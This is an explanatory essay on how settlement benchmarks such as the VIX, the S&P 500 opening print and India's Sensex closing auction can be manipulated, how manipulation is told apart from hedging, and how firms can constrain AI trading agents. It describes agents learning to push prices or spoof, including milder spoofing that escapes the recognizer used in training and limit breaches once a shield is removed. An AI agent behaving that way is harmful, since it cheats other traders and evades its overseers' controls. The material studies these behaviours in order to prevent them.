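Options with low strikes therefore have a large influence. With the S&P 500 at 2,690, a one-cent rise in the price of a put with a strike of 1,400 adds about 3.7 times as much as a one-cent rise in an option with a strike of 2,690, if the gaps between strikes are equal. Few people trade such puts, since they pay only if the market falls by almost half within a month.

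Futures and options on the VIX settle against a special version of the index, which Cboe calculates from the prices in a morning auction of S&P 500 options. A trader with a large VIX position can therefore gain by briefly pushing up the prices of some very cheap options.

Griffin and Shams (2018), in *Manipulation in the VIX?*, found that trading in S&P 500 options jumped at settlement, but only in the out-of-the-money options that enter the VIX formula. The jump was larger in options with more influence on the VIX, including those whose influence is discontinuous. The formula leaves out options that have no bid, so a tiny bid can bring one in and make the index jump. They also looked at a similar European contract with an entirely different settlement procedure. They concluded that manipulation, rather than hedging, explained the results.

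Cboe replied that traders were replacing VIX futures with S&P 500 options. Suppose a fund holds VIX futures as protection against a turbulent market. The futures expire today, but the options that determine their settlement price have about 30 days left. If the fund wants to stay protected, it can buy those options in the auction, in the proportions the formula gives. If the auction price rises, the fund pays more for the options but receives correspondingly more on its futures. In the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change* (2018), Cboe writes that such a trader is "likely to be indifferent" to the settlement price. If the fund bought the options an hour later, their prices might have changed, and the payout on its futures would not make up for the difference.

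This is the main innocent explanation for heavy trading at any settlement, and is why the grain company closes its hedge in the settlement window, even when the market is thin. Cboe accepts that many hedgers buying at once can cause an imbalance.

Its reply could explain the pattern across options, but Griffin and Shams answered that buying every option in the formula's proportions is also the cheapest way to move the VIX. The pattern therefore fits hedging and manipulation equally well.

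The auction of 18 April 2018 made the disagreement more urgent. One trader's orders made up about 90% of the buying interest, according to CAIA's *The CBOE and VIX* (2018). In Bloomberg's *Does the VIX Need Fixing?* (2018), one of the two VIX researchers says the order was for 212,000 contracts and the settlement price differed from the index seconds later by more than 12%. The trader paid 40 cents for the 1,400-strike put, three or four times its price minutes before and after. Cboe said the auction had worked as intended.

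Craig Pirrong, a finance professor at the University of Houston, objected that honest traders often work hard to reduce their price impact. Failing to do so is good reason for suspicion when a trader has nothing to offset the higher price. But a fund that replaces its whole VIX position gets the overpayment back on its futures, so it has little reason to limit its price impact.

Some of the gap between the settlement price and the ordinary VIX may also come from how Cboe calculates them. The ordinary index uses the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, while the settlement price uses actual trades. If most trades in an auction take place at the bid, the settlement price will be lower than the ordinary index even if nobody has manipulated it. Cboe gave this explanation for a large drop on 20 December 2017, according to BloombergQuint's *Is the VIX Being Gamed?*.

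### A test that was too blunt

In *Has the VIX Been Manipulated?*, Saha, Malkiel and Rinaudo (2018) reached the opposite conclusion from Griffin and Shams. They built a model that predicts the VIX from recent returns and volatility in the S&P 500, using data from 1998 to 2007. They reasoned that if manipulation began in 2008, the predictions should be worse from then on. The average error was 2.8 points in the first period and 2.7 points from 2008 to April 2018. Of 234 days on which VIX contracts expired, ten (4.3%) had a settlement price unusually far from the prediction, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

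The model is too imprecise to answer the question. The VIX averaged about 20 over the two decades, so a 12% deviation like the one in April 2018 would be about 2.4 points, which is less than the model's average error. A manipulator could distort every settlement by that much without standing out. Saha and colleagues did not use intraday data, and they accept that their findings don't necessarily contradict those of Griffin and Shams.

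US courts haven't settled the matter either. In January 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of two lawsuits over 2018 VIX losses because one plaintiff had sued too late and the other had not adequately alleged an injury, according to Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley, Barclays Duck Appeal Over VIX Manipulation Claim* (2026).

A trader can also hedge and interfere with the settlement at the same time. Cboe fined the trading firm Akuna $1,275,000 over three VIX settlements in 2016 and 2017, the business publication CFO reported. Akuna bought or sold a range of S&P 500 options to offset its expiring positions. It also placed minimum-price orders that made some of these options more likely to get a bid and so count in the settlement. Akuna probably wanted the settlement to match the options in its hedge. It made only $6,726 from the improper trades, and Cboe reportedly did not find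 that the firm had intended to manipulate the settlement auction.

### A price spike with two explanations

There is a similar argument about the S&P 500 itself. Many options on the index settle on the third Friday of the month, at a level calculated from the first trade in each share that morning. Baltussen, Terstegge and Whelan (2024), in *The Derivative Payoff Bias*, found that from 2003 to 2021 this level averaged about 0.18% above the previous evening's close, and that the index then fell back by around noon. They found no such pattern around the Friday close, when other S&P 500 options settle.

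A screen for manipulation would look for a price spike that disappears after settlement. In the January 2024 version of their paper, the researchers considered this pattern consistent with both manipulation and hedging. Professional traders held positions that gained from the spike, and they increased those positions as expiry approached.

By September, Baltussen and colleagues favored a hedging explanation based on how options lose their sensitivity to the index overnight. Suppose a dealer owns call options that are slightly out of the money and gain as much from a small rise in the index as 300 shares of an index fund would. To offset this, the dealer sells 300 shares. If the index stays where it is, the options will expire worthless in the morning, so their sensitivity falls towards zero overnight and the dealer has to buy the shares back. Traders call this change in sensitivity over time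 "charm".

On the average third Friday, dealers needed to buy at least $280 million of shares for this reason, close to the $306 million by which buy orders exceeded sell orders overnight. Hedging therefore seems the better explanation for the average spike. But dealers' charm accounted for only about 3% of the variation in overnight returns before these settlements, so it is little help in identifying who moved the price on any particular Friday. "It's impossible to prove if it's manipulation or hedging," Whelan said in Advisor Perspectives' *S&P 500 Options Quirk Mints Billions, Stirring Manipulation Talk* (2023).

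### Joining orders to positions

The most useful method compares a trader's orders with everything else the trader holds. An investigator first finds all the accounts with the same owner and calculates how much their contracts gain for each unit the benchmark rises. The investigator then estimates how far the trader's orders moved the benchmark and compares the loss on those orders with the gain on the contracts.

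Suppose four traders each buy 1,000 units in a closing auction. Each purchase raises the settlement price by 0.10, and the price falls back afterwards. Everyone in an auction pays the same price, so each trader overpays by 100 in total. Their orders are identical, but their results are not:

| Trader | Benchmark exposure | Gain on contracts | Total result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index fund with no contracts | 0 | 0 | −100 |
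| Hedger replacing its whole position | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Manipulator | 2,000 | 200 | +100 |
| Hedger replacing half its position | 2,000 | 200 | +100 |

In a simple model of price impact, each unit bought raises the price by k, so a trader with exposure E who buys q units makes a net gain of kq(E − q) from moving the price. A trader who hedges fully buys E units and gains nothing from the move. A manipulator gains most by buying E/2 units.

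To tell manipulation from hedging, investigators need to check how much larger a trader's VIX contracts are than its purchase, and whether their directions fit a hedge. SEBI's case against Jane Street relies heavily on this kind of comparison. Finding the VIX position that the Bloomberg article calls the key to the April 2018 auction would not have been enough, because the honest fund in Cboe's explanation also holds VIX contracts that gain when it buys.

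The last two traders in the table look the same even with complete data for that day, but their behavior on other days may distinguish them. The hedger wants to keep the units it bought, while the manipulator has no further use for them. A manipulator also has little reason to trade when the auction is too busy to move its price cheaply, and good reason to build up its contracts shortly before settlement. Risk limits or instructions written before the trade could support the hedger's explanation, if the firm followed them.

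A thesis by Manuel Leininger applied part of this method to the VIX. Harbourfront Technologies' *VIX Manipulation* (2024) reports that Leininger used Cboe data from 2011 to 2018, broken down by type of investor. Customers, a group that includes hedge funds and money managers, moved auction prices in the direction that benefited their VIX positions. Changes in their exposure the day before settlement also predicted the direction of the price move. Customers gained $91 million from the price deviations.

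This is stronger evidence than a jump in volume, because a group only replacing its expiring positions in full should have gained roughly nothing. However, the data combine many customers, so one fund's manipulation could be mixed with another's honest hedging. The whole group also gained only about $1 million per monthly settlement, and hedgers who replaced part of their positions could have earned some of that. To separate manipulation from hedging, a researcher would need each trader's orders and positions. Dai and colleagues faced the same problem with Polymarket, where they could see each wallet's bets but not who had traded on Binance.

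### Machine-learned detectors

A machine-learning detector can weigh many signs at once, but it needs examples to train on. In 2014 Koosha Golmohammadi, Osmar Zaiane and David Díaz trained several kinds of program on US shares manipulated in 2003. The best one caught 89% of the manipulated examples but wrongly flagged 17% of the honest ones, which is far too many for a busy exchange.

Few cases of manipulation are labeled, and those are probably the easiest to catch. If there are about 300 hidden manipulations for every prosecuted one, a detector trained on all closing prices will learn to classify most manipulation as honest trading. A detector trained on past enforcement cases also has no examples of how a learning agent might spread its orders.

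Some detectors work without labeled examples by learning what ordinary trading looks like and flagging whatever differs from it. But a large hedge is also unusual, and a manipulator who pushes the price at every settlement may come to look ordinary.

Timothée Fabre and Damien Challet took another approach to detecting spoofing in 2025. They trained a neural network to predict how new orders affect prices on cryptocurrency exchanges, then calculated whether a trader could profit from placing each large order as a spoof. Over four days in December 2024, 31% of large orders could have been profitable spoofs, though many of them may have been honest. A similar calculation for settlement prices would flag every large hedger in a thin market.

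Traders can also adapt to a detector. In a laboratory market described in *Pricing accuracy, liquidity and trader behavior with closing price manipulation* (Comerton-Forde and Putniņš), manipulators adapted when detection carried a penalty.

### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when manipulation is rare. Suppose an exchange checks 1,000,000 account-days, each covering one account's trading on one day, and 100 of them are manipulative. A detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

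true alerts = 95% × 100 = 95

false alerts = 1% × 999,900 = 9,999

The exchange receives 10,094 alerts, of which 95 are true, fewer than one in a hundred. One analyst spending an hour on each alert would need about five years to review them all.

The share of alerts that are true depends on how common manipulation is. If 1.1% of the account-days were manipulative, the thesis's estimate for closing prices, the same detector would produce 10,450 true alerts and 9,890 false ones, so slightly more than half of its alerts would be correct. Nobody can calculate the probability of guilt from the detector's accuracy alone, because the real rate of manipulation in a particular market is unknown.

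An alert is therefore a good reason to ask a firm about its other positions, but it is very weak proof of manipulation by itself. Suppose a check of those positions keeps 90% of the true alerts and clears 98% of the false ones. About 86 true and 200 false alerts would remain, so 30% would be true. That is a large improvement, but it is still below the balance of probability that a civil case usually requires.

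Repeated alerts against the same account are stronger evidence of manipulation only if false alerts occur more or less at random. If they do, a detector with a 1% false-alert rate has a one-in-a-million chance of producing three false alerts in a row. But a grain company that closes a large hedge at every settlement will trigger the detector for the same legitimate reason each time. An investigator would need to compare the company's futures with the grain it owes to learn whether thirty alerts reflect anything more than regular hedging.

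## How can a benchmark be made harder to move?

Better benchmark design makes it more expensive or less profitable to move the benchmark, whatever the trader's motive. Unlike an alert about a suspicious trade, it doesn't require an investigator to work out why the trader bought. But changes to a benchmark can also hurt its honest users. *Benchmarks in Search Markets* (Duffie, Dworczak and Zhu, 2017) showed that in markets without a central exchange, a benchmark can reduce the cost of searching for a fair price and increase beneficial trade. A benchmark that nobody could move but that no longer tracked the market would lose those benefits.

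### How much should each trade count?

In *Robust benchmark design*, Duffie and Dworczak (2021) treat a benchmark as an estimate of fair market value that an administrator calculates from trades whose parties may profit from distorting it. They look for the best linear formula, that is, the best weighted sum of the trade prices.

Small trades should have little weight in a benchmark because they are cheap to distort. Suppose a settlement window contains nine trades of 100 units and one trade of a single unit, and a trader with a long exposure of 500 units to the benchmark overpays by 1 on the single unit. In a simple average, that trade counts for a tenth, so the benchmark rises by 0.1 and the trader gains 50. In a volume-weighted average price (VWAP), it counts for only 1/901, so the trader gains about 0.55, which is less than the 1 they overpaid.

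The VWAP has a different weakness when one trade is very large. If the tenth trade is for 8,100 units, it makes up 90% of the VWAP, and its parties almost set the benchmark by themselves. The VWAP also becomes less accurate, because individual prices can differ from fair value for innocent reasons, such as one party being in a hurry. If each price typically differs from fair value by 1, independently of the others, the simple average typically differs by about 0.32 and the VWAP by about 0.90. Duffie and Dworczak's best formula therefore gives small trades little weight and weights large trades nearly equally.

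However, a trader can exploit equal weights by splitting orders. If the trader divided the large trade into 81 trades of 100 units, those trades would again make up 90% of the benchmark. Splitting has no effect on a VWAP. Duffie and Dworczak prove that only one linear formula resists a certain form of collusion among traders. Their analysis gives a theoretical basis for the VWAP, which is also a sensible choice when the administrator lacks the data to set finer weights.

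### Combining several sources

*Optimal Benchmark Design under Costly Manipulation* (Hernando-Veciana, 2025) examines how to combine prices so that moving the benchmark by a given amount costs a manipulator the most. The best method depends on whether the manipulator's costs come mainly from how far it moves each price or from how many prices it moves.

Whether an average or a median of exchange prices is harder to move depends on how the manipulator's costs grow with the size of the move. Suppose 11 exchanges show the same price and a manipulator wants to raise the benchmark by 1. If moving one exchange's price by x costs x², the cheapest way to raise the average is to move all 11 prices by 1, which costs 11. Raising the median requires moving only six prices by 1, which costs 6. If each exchange instead costs a flat 5 to move by any amount, the manipulator can raise the average for 5 by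 moving one price by 11, but raising the median still requires moving six prices and costs 30. Flat costs are common on blockchains, where every transaction carries a fee.

Hernando-Veciana finds that a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest prices, can be best when both kinds of cost matter. If the cost depends only on how far a price is pushed, each market's weight should be proportional to the cost of pushing its price a little further.

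These results assume that the manipulator must push each price separately. That was not true of Polymarket's oracle, because arbitrage carried a push on Binance to the other exchanges. Medians protect well against one faulty or dishonest source, but much less against a push that spreads from one source to the others. They also discard information when prices genuinely differ between exchanges.

### Real trades instead of estimates

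The last panel banks stopped submitting figures for dollar LIBOR in June 2023. Its main replacement, SOFR, is the volume-weighted median interest rate on overnight loans secured by US government bonds. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates it from more than $2 trillion of loans a day. US officials estimated that the borrowing behind three-month dollar LIBOR was only about $500 million on a typical day.

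A trader can no longer move the rate by asking a colleague for a favor. The trader would have to make or influence a very large volume of real loans, and a single loan at an absurd rate would be weighted only by its size. This protection doesn't depend on who is trading, so it should also work against an autonomous trading agent.

But SOFR, unlike LIBOR, leaves out the extra interest that banks pay when lenders doubt their ability to repay, so a bank's own borrowing costs can rise in a crisis while the rate on its loans to customers falls. A rate based on real trades can also jump without any manipulation. SOFR rose from 2.43% to 5.25% in one day in September 2019, when cash ran short. And borrowers who want to know their interest bill in advance need a forward-looking rate, which comes from trading in SOFR futures, a different market that someone could try to manipulate.

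### Longer windows and longer contracts

In February 2015, the administrator of the 4 p.m. currency fix widened its window from one minute to five. A burst of buying that moves the price for ten seconds affects a sixth of a one-minute average but only a thirtieth of a five-minute one. Martin Evans and three co-authors found in a 2018 paper for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority that the change made the fix more robust but harder for users to match with their own trades.

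The second effect arises because, if exchange rates move randomly, the typical gap between the price at the start of a window and the window's average grows with the square root of the window's length. A fund that trades all at once therefore faces a gap about 2.2 times as large with a five-minute window as with a one-minute window. It can trade in small pieces instead, but then other traders have five minutes to notice and trade ahead of it.

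Polymarket's switch to a one-minute average in August 2026 had a clearer effect, removing the concentration of late trading in undecided contracts. Dai and colleagues found that the last ten seconds still had somewhat more one-sided trading than before the contracts existed, but that trading no longer moved the price detectably.

Manipulation was also largely absent from the fifteen-minute Bitcoin contracts, even when they settled on a single reading, because fewer of them end close to the strike. A trading program could still wait for the few that do, so averaging is a safer protection than longer contracts. Traders lose little from either change except the appeal of a very quick bet.

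### India's closing auction

A closing auction gathers orders that would otherwise trade at different times, so a manipulator has to outweigh all of them at once. Michael Pagano and Robert Schwartz found in 2003 that introducing a closing auction in Paris lowered trading costs and improved price discovery.

India introduced its own closing auction on 3 August 2026 for shares that have derivatives. Closing prices had been VWAPs over the last half hour. SEBI expected the auction to help large orders, index funds and the settlement of derivatives, according to Outlook Business' *SEBI to Introduce New Framework in Equity Cash Segment*. The futures industry association FIA (2025) had warned of thin trading after the close and too little time for traders to manage expiring contracts on single shares.

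Ordinary trading stopped at 15:15, and each exchange calculated a reference price for each share. From 15:20 people could place orders within 3% of it, while the exchanges published the price at which the auction would currently clear. The auction ended at a random moment between 15:28 and 15:30. Each exchange then chose the price at which the most shares could trade, and index options expiring that day settled on the resulting index level.

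On 13 August, options on the Sensex, an index of 30 large companies, expired on the BSE exchange in Mumbai. The indicated index jumped three times during the auction, once by 362 points in two seconds. Six days later, SEBI issued an interim order against Copthall Mauritius Investment, a unit of JPMorgan, and Mansi Share and Stock Broking, a local broker. The order's text appears in the Metropolitan Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI Ex-Parte Interim Order in the matter of manipulative trades during CAS* (2026). SEBI barred Copthall from trading and Mansi from trading for its own account, and impounded ₹3.67 crore, Outlook Money reported.

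SEBI alleges that Copthall placed buy orders for shares across the index, close to 3% above the reference prices, to raise the value of its options. Copthall bought about ₹191 crore of Sensex shares in the BSE auction, 86.6% of all purchases of those shares. At 15:26:21 it cancelled another ₹98 crore of buy orders.

Mansi, by contrast, allegedly pushed the indicated index down. It offered 1.265 million shares in eight companies, many well below the reference price, and cancelled all the orders by 15:26:05. While the orders were lowering the index, it sold put options that would otherwise have expired worthless. SEBI found no preliminary sign that the two firms were working together.

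Copthall had an incentive to push up the Sensex, because its options gained ₹123,400 for each point the index rose. The 250-point rise from the reference level to the close was therefore worth about ₹3.1 crore. If Copthall overpaid for its auction purchases by the same percentage as the index rose, the overpayment cost it only about ₹0.6 crore. The index may have risen partly for reasons other than Copthall's purchases.

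The high order prices are weaker evidence than SEBI suggests. Everyone in an auction pays the same final price, so a high limit is an ordinary way to make sure of buying. Business Today (2026) reported that the investor Deepak Shenoy also questioned this part of the case and reserved judgment on the rest. Copthall's options gave it exposure equivalent to owning about ₹960 crore of shares. A trader who wanted to keep that exposure after the options expired would have had an honest reason to buy the whole index at the close, though the cancelled orders are harder to explain that way.

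JPMorgan declined to comment, according to Business Standard's *JPMorgan, Jane Street probes show India scrutinizing Wall Street traders* (2026). Copthall was likely to argue that any breach was technical and planned to seek clarification, according to Business Today's *JPMorgan unit likely to argue Sebi breach was technical, says report* (2026). It was unlikely to appeal for now.

Whatever the motives, the auction had two weaknesses as a settlement method. It was small, with purchases of Sensex shares totalling about ₹221 crore, less than a quarter of the value behind one trader's options. The options also kept trading during the auction, so a trader could profit from moving the indicated index without affecting the final price. The random ending did not prevent this, because both firms had cancelled their orders before 15:28.

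On 3 September SEBI (2026) announced a review of the settlement method. Its final rules, described in IANS's *SEBI revises closing auction timings, retains 30-minute VWAP for expiry-day settlement* (2026), keep the auction for closing prices but settle expiring derivatives on a half-hour VWAP. From 7 December, expiring index contracts will also stop trading at 15:30, when the auction begins, which should prevent profits like the one Mansi allegedly made. SEBI plans to wait at least a year before making further changes, according to Free Press Journal's *SEBI To Wait At Least One Year Before Further CAS Rule Changes*.

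The half-hour VWAP draws on far more trading than the August auction did, but it is the method Jane Street allegedly exploited. Under the new arrangement, arbitrageurs and hedgers also can no longer exactly offset an expiring option with a trade at the close, because their options settle at one price and index funds trade at another.

### Smaller positions and smoother payouts

A regulator can also reduce the reward for moving a benchmark. Since 2025, SEBI has limited each trader's position in index options, measured as the equivalent position in futures, as explained in SEBI's *Review of existing position limits for Trading Members in Equity Derivatives Segment*. The net limit during the day is ₹5,000 crore, and Jane Street's position on 10 July 2024 was almost nine times as large, at ₹44,154 crore. In the simple model of price impact, the maximum profit from moving a benchmark grows with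 the square of the trader's exposure, so reducing that position to the limit would cut the maximum profit by a factor of almost 80.

But Copthall's position was less than a fifth of that limit. A fixed limit can be too loose when the market that sets the price is thin, so it would be better to tie the limit to the volume in the settlement window. This would burden large honest hedgers, who may need an exemption or have to use several contracts.

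Exchanges could also replace yes-or-no payouts with gradual ones. In the earlier example of 10,000 contracts, pushing the price by 0.10 cost about 50 and won 10,000. If the payout instead rose steadily from 0 to 1 as the price rose by 1, the same push would gain only 1,000. That would still be profitable, but the trader's exposure could no longer rise sharply in the last seconds. Customers would lose the simplicity of an all-or-nothing bet.

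### What the rules require

Under IOSCO's 2013 principles, administrators should anchor benchmarks in real arm's-length trades where they can, publish their methods and control conflicts of interest. They should also compare the size of the underlying market with the volume of contracts that refer to it. By that measure, the Sensex auction was too small. The principles are voluntary unless a country writes them into law.

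The European Union's Benchmarks Regulation requires administrators to use sufficient data and to report suspected manipulation. Since January 2026, a narrower version has mainly covered critical benchmarks, benchmarks used in at least €50 billion of contracts, climate benchmarks and some commodity benchmarks. The regulation exempts the settlement prices of clearing houses and the reference price of a single financial instrument. It therefore does not cover many of the prices that an agent could most easily move, though the EU's ban on market manipulation still applies to the trader.

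US law instead regulates the contract. An exchange may list only futures and event contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", but it can usually certify this itself. CME Group did so in November 2025 for hourly yes-or-no contracts that settle on a volume-weighted average price over a minute or less, according to Dai and colleagues.

Benchmarks that depend on a named source need other protections. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co. on Markets* (Gil, 2026) reports that since 14 August 2026 the prediction market Kalshi has settled some weather contracts on data from The Weather Company instead of the US National Weather Service. The Weather Company may earn a fee when its readers open Kalshi accounts. This gives it a commercial interest in the market, the kind of conflict that IOSCO wants administrators to manage, although it gives the company no reason to favor one side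 of a bet. Whether the new data are harder to tamper with depends largely on how many thermometers contribute to each figure.

### Would these protections stop a learning agent?

An agent that learns by trial and error will look for whatever a new rule leaves profitable.

| Protection | What an agent could try | How well it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Real trades | Trading when few others do | Well in a huge market, poorly in a thin one |
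| Longer window | Buying early, or throughout | Well if price impact fades quickly |
| Several sources | Pushing the largest and letting arbitrage do the rest | Poorly if the sources follow one another |
| Random end | Placing real orders and leaving them in | Poorly, except against orders meant to be cancelled at the last moment |
| Position limit | Using several accounts, or choosing thinner markets | Well if someone adds up the accounts and adjusts the limit |
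| Gradual payout | Making smaller pushes more often | Partly, since large exposures still pay |

Agents are also well suited to finding unusual cases that a benchmark's formula handles badly. In the VIX auction, or in a corn settlement window with no trades, a tiny order can move the benchmark far more than its size suggests. An administrator could look for such flaws before launch by training an agent to manipulate the benchmark in a simulator, much as Shearer and Rauterberg did with a VWAP.

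## What can a firm build into its agent and the controls around it?

A firm usually can't change how a benchmark is calculated, but it chooses its agent's reward and decides which of the agent's orders can reach the market.

### Taking the exposure out of the reward

Shearer and Rauterberg trained their manipulator with a reward that included its benchmark contract, so an obvious safeguard is to leave the contract out. If the firm with the corn program rewards it only for its profit or loss on futures, buying 300 futures in the settlement window and selling them the next morning loses $30,000, and training makes the program less likely to do it again. In the simple model of price impact, the reward shrinks from kEq − kq²/2 to −kq²/2, which is highest when the agent buys nothing.

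The contracts can still influence the program through selection. Suppose the firm trains twenty versions on futures alone, and one happens to buy near the close. The firm then ranks the versions by the whole desk's profit, including profit on the contracts, and keeps the winner. It has now selected the version that moves the settlement price, even though no version was rewarded for doing so. If the firm builds next month's versions from the winner, they may buy even more near the close.

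Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, produced this effect in small artificial tasks. In one, a program played a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Defecting earned more reward in the current round, while cooperating raised the reward in the next. The researchers set the program to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should always have defected. Simple learning methods mostly did, although one common method sometimes failed. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many programs at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Failures could then become frequent, because the selection step depended on later rewards that the programs themselves were supposed to ignore.

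Krueger and colleagues also tried moving programs between copies of the environment, so that no program could benefit from changes it had made to its environment. This worked in the small tasks but not in a simulated content recommendation system. A simpler remedy for a trading firm is to select versions by the same reward it trains them on.

A firm could also keep total profit in the reward but hide its contracts from the agent. This helps only if the firm's exposure changes direction unpredictably, so that pushing the settlement price in a given direction hurts the firm as often as it helps. A grain company that always owes farmers the settlement price gains whenever that price falls, so its agent could learn to sell near the close without ever seeing a contract. Hiding the contracts also prevents proper hedging, since the agent can't work out how many futures the firm needs.

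The firm could calculate the hedge elsewhere and give the agent only an order, such as selling 1,000 futures today. But if the firm rewards the agent for selling above the settlement price, it creates a new benchmark exposure. The agent can sell some futures early and the rest heavily in the settlement window, which lowers the price it has to beat. The CFTC accused Optiver of similar conduct. Rewarding the agent for staying close to the settlement price, with equal penalties for selling above and below it, removes that incentive and still suits a company that wants to match what it owes its farmers.

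Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a more general solution. They call part of an agent's environment "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for, and one of their examples is the market price of an asset. The designer calculates the agent's reward as if its actions had no effect on the delicate part. For a settlement price, that would mean:

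reward = trading result + E × (settlement price if the agent had not traded)

A simulator can supply the last term by running each session twice, with and without the agent, using the same news and random events. With an exposure of 10,000 and k at 0.0001, buying 10,000 units still costs the agent 5,000, but the reward excludes the gain from the one-point rise the agent causes. If news raises the price by a point, the reward includes the full 10,000 gain. A firm that also penalizes large swings in the reward can therefore train the agent to hedge against news without training it to push the price.

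An agent trained with this reward would probably hedge too little. A fund that replaces an expiring position normally gets any overpayment back through its contracts, but the reward leaves out that refund. The reward's accuracy also depends on the simulator's model of price impact, because nobody can observe what the settlement price would have been without the agent. Farquhar and colleagues warn that an agent with no incentive to influence something may still affect it as a side effect, as any large hedge does. Their experiments concerned content recommendation, not trading.

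### Penalties and limits in training

A firm can instead keep total profit as the reward and subtract a penalty for moving the benchmark. If the penalty is λ per unit of price movement, then in the simple model

reward = kEq − kq²/2 − λkq

The agent's reward is highest when it buys q = E − λ units, where E is the exposure and λ is the penalty, so the penalty offsets the exposure only up to a fixed amount. A penalty of 10,000 stops the agent from pushing the price when the exposure is 10,000. If the exposure later doubles and the firm retrains the agent with the same penalty, the agent will again learn to buy 10,000 units.

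Constrained reinforcement learning sets a limit on an unwanted effect, and many versions adjust a penalty during training until the agent stays within the limit. According to *Constrained Policy Optimization for Provably Fair Order Matching* (2026), the penalty can oscillate for a long time before settling, and another leading method has trouble when measurements of the violation are noisy. Measurements of an agent's effect on a settlement price are very noisy, because the effect may be a fraction of a cent on a day when the price moves several cents. A limit on something the firm can count, such as contracts traded in the settlement window, is easier to enforce.

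Some unwanted behavior is hard to count because each order looks innocent by itself. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, dealt with this by running a hand-written spoofing program in a simulated market, then training a neural network to recognize the program's activity from sequences of 20 orders and cancellations. The network scored each sequence from 0 to 1.

Byrd then used the score to guide a learning agent in two ways. The first multiplied the agent's profit on a closed position by one minus the score, so a $1,000 profit with a score of 0.8 counted as $200. The second made the agent less likely to choose any action that would raise the score. These are the average results per simulated day:

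| Agent | Profit | Spoofing score | Result for traders who watch the order book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to cancel orders | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| No guidance | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| Reduced reward | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |
| Less likely to choose suspicious actions | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |

Both methods cut the score by more than 90% and kept about a third of the profit. But the guided agents still earned about 50 times as much as the agent that couldn't cancel orders, and the traders who watch the order book still lost nearly 50 times as much. Some of this difference may come from lawful strategies that need cancellations. The guided agents may also have found milder forms of spoofing that the recognizer missed. The scores wouldn't show this, because they come from the same recognizer that guided the training. Byrd acknowledges that the method can inhibit only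 what the recognizer detects.

To tell manipulation from hedging, a recognizer for settlement prices would also need to know the firm's benchmark exposure. The firm can supply that information much more easily than an exchange can.

Hard limits don't depend on what the agent has learned. The execution agent in *TT-DAC-PS* (2026), for example, can't trade more than a fixed amount in any step, and in the last step it must sell everything it has left. A firm that copied this design would need to set the deadline well away from the close, or the forced sale could land in the settlement window.

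In *Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits*, Borjigin and He (2025) combined penalties in training with a separate filter, which they call a shield. Their agent had to sell 100,000 shares on two exchanges over a simulated day. If it tried to take more than 10% of an exchange's volume in a minute, the shield cut the order to that limit.

Over 100 test days, selling cost the shielded agent an average of 0.0215% of the shares' value. It cost an agent without the shield 0.0205%, a difference that could easily be chance. The unshielded agent broke a limit 1.7 times a day. Tightening the cap to 5% raised the shielded agent's cost to about 0.035%. The violation counts call for some caution, because the results also show no violations for a crude strategy that took nearly all of the market's volume.

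Borjigin and He also switched the shield off partway through some runs. In one, the agent soon sold about 20% of a minute's volume, although training had penalized it for exceeding 10%. Without the shield, the training penalties were not enough to keep the agent within the limit.

### Checks between the agent and the market

Borjigin and He didn't test their cap on a benchmark, but a firm could apply one to a settlement window. If 3,000 corn futures trade in that minute, a 10% cap would let the corn program make all 300 of its purchases. But a grain company that needs to sell 1,000 futures to close an honest hedge could sell only 300. The cap limits how much damage an agent can do, but here it would restrict only the hedger.

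A pre-trade gate, a check that can reject an order before it reaches the market, works better if it also uses the firm's exposure. Suppose three grain companies each owe farmers the settlement price on 5 million bushels. The gate adds up everything each company holds just before the window opens:

| Futures held as a hedge | Net gain from a one-cent fall | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0 | Allows the company to sell all 1,000 |
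| 800 | $10,000 | Asks a person to approve the sale |
| None | $50,000 | Rejects sales in the window |

This rule works for a company closing a hedge, but it would wrongly stop a fund replacing one. It would stop the fund in Cboe's explanation of the VIX auction, for example, because that fund gains on its futures when its purchases raise the price. Somebody would have to enter into the gate that the fund intends to keep the options it buys. The gate also needs complete data, and a grain company may well record its contracts with farmers in one system and its futures in another.

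An agent can send orders too quickly for a person to approve each one, but a person can approve a plan beforehand, with a maximum quantity, a reason for trading in the settlement window and an account of what will happen to the position afterwards. Kurshan and colleagues propose something similar for financial AI in general. In their design, firms give agents less autonomy in high-risk settings and require human approval there, while small control programs beside each model enforce limits within milliseconds. It would be sensible to require approval for settlement windows in which the firm has a large exposure. The person approving the plan must see that exposure, since a manager who sees only the expected profit has little reason to refuse.

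A kill switch stops the agent and cancels its waiting orders. It helps when a program runs out of control, but it can't remove completed trades from a VWAP. If staff take 20 seconds to react in a one-minute window, the agent's orders may already have affected a third of the average, so the switch should trip automatically at a preset limit. Stopping can also leave a legitimate hedge half finished, so someone should know how to complete it by hand.

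### Two language models behind a gate

In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) measured how such controls affect language-model agents. They ran 1,680 simulated sessions, 1,440 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Once a minute for 12 minutes, the model received the order book, its own orders and trades, and the reason for any rejection, then sent new orders. Its task was either to buy 40 lots cheaply or to act as a market maker. Some sessions had no gate, and others had gates that limited single orders or the total size of the model's waiting orders.

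A detector checked the orders for several suspicious patterns, including some that resemble spoofing. Every alert was for a self-match, in which the model's new order traded with one of its own waiting orders. Regulators worry about self-matches because they create a false appearance of trading, but here they look like carelessness. Sonnet self-matched in 10 of 30 market-making sessions with no gate and no instructions beyond the task. Haiku did so in 3 of 240 sessions without a gate.

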